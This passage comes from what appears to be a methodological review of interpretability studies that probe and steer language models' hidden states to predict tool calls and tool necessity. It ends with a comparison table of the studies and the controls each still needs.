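| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

(The abstract gives the range as 7–79%.) A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

Adding the difference once would move the average "no tool" state to the average "tool" state. The results in the table come from adding 12 times the difference, or 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. At the weakest settings, 4 and 10 times the difference, steering changed between 3% and 29% of decisions. Adding the difference only once might change very few.

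The steering also continued while the model wrote its reasoning and answer, so it could have changed the outcome by making a tool call more likely at the end, without altering any decision the model had made before it began to reason. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could set the volume. Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song when it wasn't steered, but set the volume to 100 when it was. Applying the vector only at the last position before the reasoning would test the claim about early decisions more directly.

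### Would the prompt alone predict the choice?

Before the model generates anything, its hidden state can't contain more information about the later choice than the prompt does. A useful baseline for the probe is therefore a simple classifier that reads the prompt, which Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report.

Some When2Call prompts list no tools, so the model has nothing to call. The BFCL test combines two collections, one in which the tools don't match the request and another of simple requests that a tool can answer. If the models usually behave sensibly, a classifier could predict whether they call a tool by detecting that a When2Call prompt lists no tools, or by recognising which collection a BFCL prompt came from.

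Mendi and Bent did include a prompt-only baseline in their study of when a model speaks in a group conversation, and their probe barely beat it when applied before the reasoning. The two studies are compatible, since a request with a suitable tool may nearly determine the choice, while a group conversation can leave the model with more to work out.

The high early scores show that the prompts largely determined the choices. If a model called a tool in 95% of runs on one kind of prompt and 5% of runs on another, equally common kind, even a probe that identified the kind of prompt perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.95. Higher scores suggest that repeated runs on the same prompt would usually end in the same choice.

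But a choice can be predictable before the model has made it. The question "17 × 24" determines the answer 408 before anyone has done the multiplication. Similarly, the probe may be detecting that no available tool fits the request, and the model later works out from this that it shouldn't call one. In that case the model still makes the choice through its reasoning, even though the reasoning nearly always reaches the same result.

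Another model's hidden states would provide a stronger baseline. Both models received the same prompts, so the researcher can train a probe on GLM-Z1-9B's states to predict Qwen3-4B's choices. If that probe does as well as one trained on Qwen3-4B's own states, the signal is probably a general feature of the request. The prompts on which the two models chose differently would be the most informative.

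### Needing a tool and calling one

Some related probes predict whether the model needs a tool, not whether it calls one. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They trained a logistic regression on the states of all layers at the last prompt token, using 900 tasks, and tested it on 2,250 others. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models.

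Much of this could come from task difficulty, which is often visible in the text. Easy tasks ask for small calculations or well-known facts, while hard ones involve trillion-scale arithmetic or invented people and events. Within each difficulty level, the scores were still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probe wasn't relying only on the level. But each level contains 15 kinds of task, and some may be much harder for a model than others. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the level and the kind of task would show how much the hidden state adds.

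These scores are weak evidence of what the model will do. By default, the smallest model made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which a model should be able to solve unaided. Sun and colleagues also used the probe to choose a sentence, such as one stating that a tool is needed, and inserted it at the start of the model's answer. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. The result is useful and shows that the model responds to the sentence, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction found by the probe.

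Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, probed four models for whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call it, using 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if the model gave at least one wrong answer in ten attempts without it, and recorded whether the model called the tool under greedy decoding. They report that both properties are often linearly decodable, but that the two probes' weights are nearly orthogonal in late layers at the last token. They conclude that models often detect the need for a tool without acting on it.

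Their counts support part of this conclusion without any probe. Llama-3.2-3B called the calculator on 25% of the problems where it needed help and on 31% of those where it didn't. Across all eight combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between needing a tool and calling one was between −0.07 and 0.23. Accurate probes for two such weakly related labels must often disagree, so we should expect their weights to differ.

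Two probes can have orthogonal weights and still read related information. If the hidden state stores a value twice, as in the earlier ablation example, probes that read different copies have orthogonal weights but nearly the same scores. To test whether the signals are related, the researcher should compare the probes' scores on new examples as well as the angle between their weights.

Decoding the call from a late layer at the last token is also unsurprising, because the model's own output layer may already decode it there. Decoding it from an earlier layer would be more informative, especially if the probe also beat a classifier given the prompt.

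The labels for necessity are noisy, which may lower the probes' scores. A model that solves a problem in 95% of attempts has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts, so similar problems will often get different labels. Cheng and colleagues measured success by the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. For most of the models, the necessity probes exceeded 0.4 at many sites on arithmetic but at far fewer on factual questions.

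Chance is unlikely to explain even the smaller number. The factual test set had about 245 questions, so a useless probe's score would have a standard error of about 0.06. Cheng and colleagues tried every layer and the last 20 tokens of each question, or several hundred probes per model. If all of them were useless and independent, the best would be expected to score only about 0.2. The weaker results on factual questions could mean that the models represent this kind of necessity less clearly, or they could reflect the smaller training set of about 570 questions, compared with 2,800 arithmetic problems.

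### The studies compared

| Study | Target and decoder | Main result | Control still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Future steps and pushes on each square; linear | Far better than probes on the board, and steering works | For the null result on move sequences, a decoder that follows the planned path |
| Wang and colleagues | Action between two states; linear | $R^2$ of 0.86–0.89 in working versions and 0.14 in a collapsed one | Rescaled vectors, other penalties and a non-linear decoder for the collapsed version |
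| Zhang and colleagues | Effect of the action, from a latent; linear | The latent can omit the action if other changes are larger or the policy is predictable | The same test on deep networks and real video |
| *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* | Action, from a latent; small neural network | Different actions often share an outcome, and so a latent | A linear probe, and accuracy on actions with matched outcomes |
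| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Tool call, before reasoning; linear | AUROC above 0.90, and steering changes 11–79% of choices at full strength | A classifier given only the prompt, and steering only before the reasoning |
| Mendi and Bent | Speaking or staying silent; linear | AUROC of 0.664 before reasoning and 0.976 after it | A classifier given the written reasoning |
| Cheng and colleagues | Need for a tool, and tool call; linear | Both often decodable, with nearly orthogonal weights | A comparison of the two probes' scores on new examples |
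| Sun and colleagues | Need for a tool; linear | AUROC of 0.89–0.96 | A classifier given only the kind of task and its difficulty |
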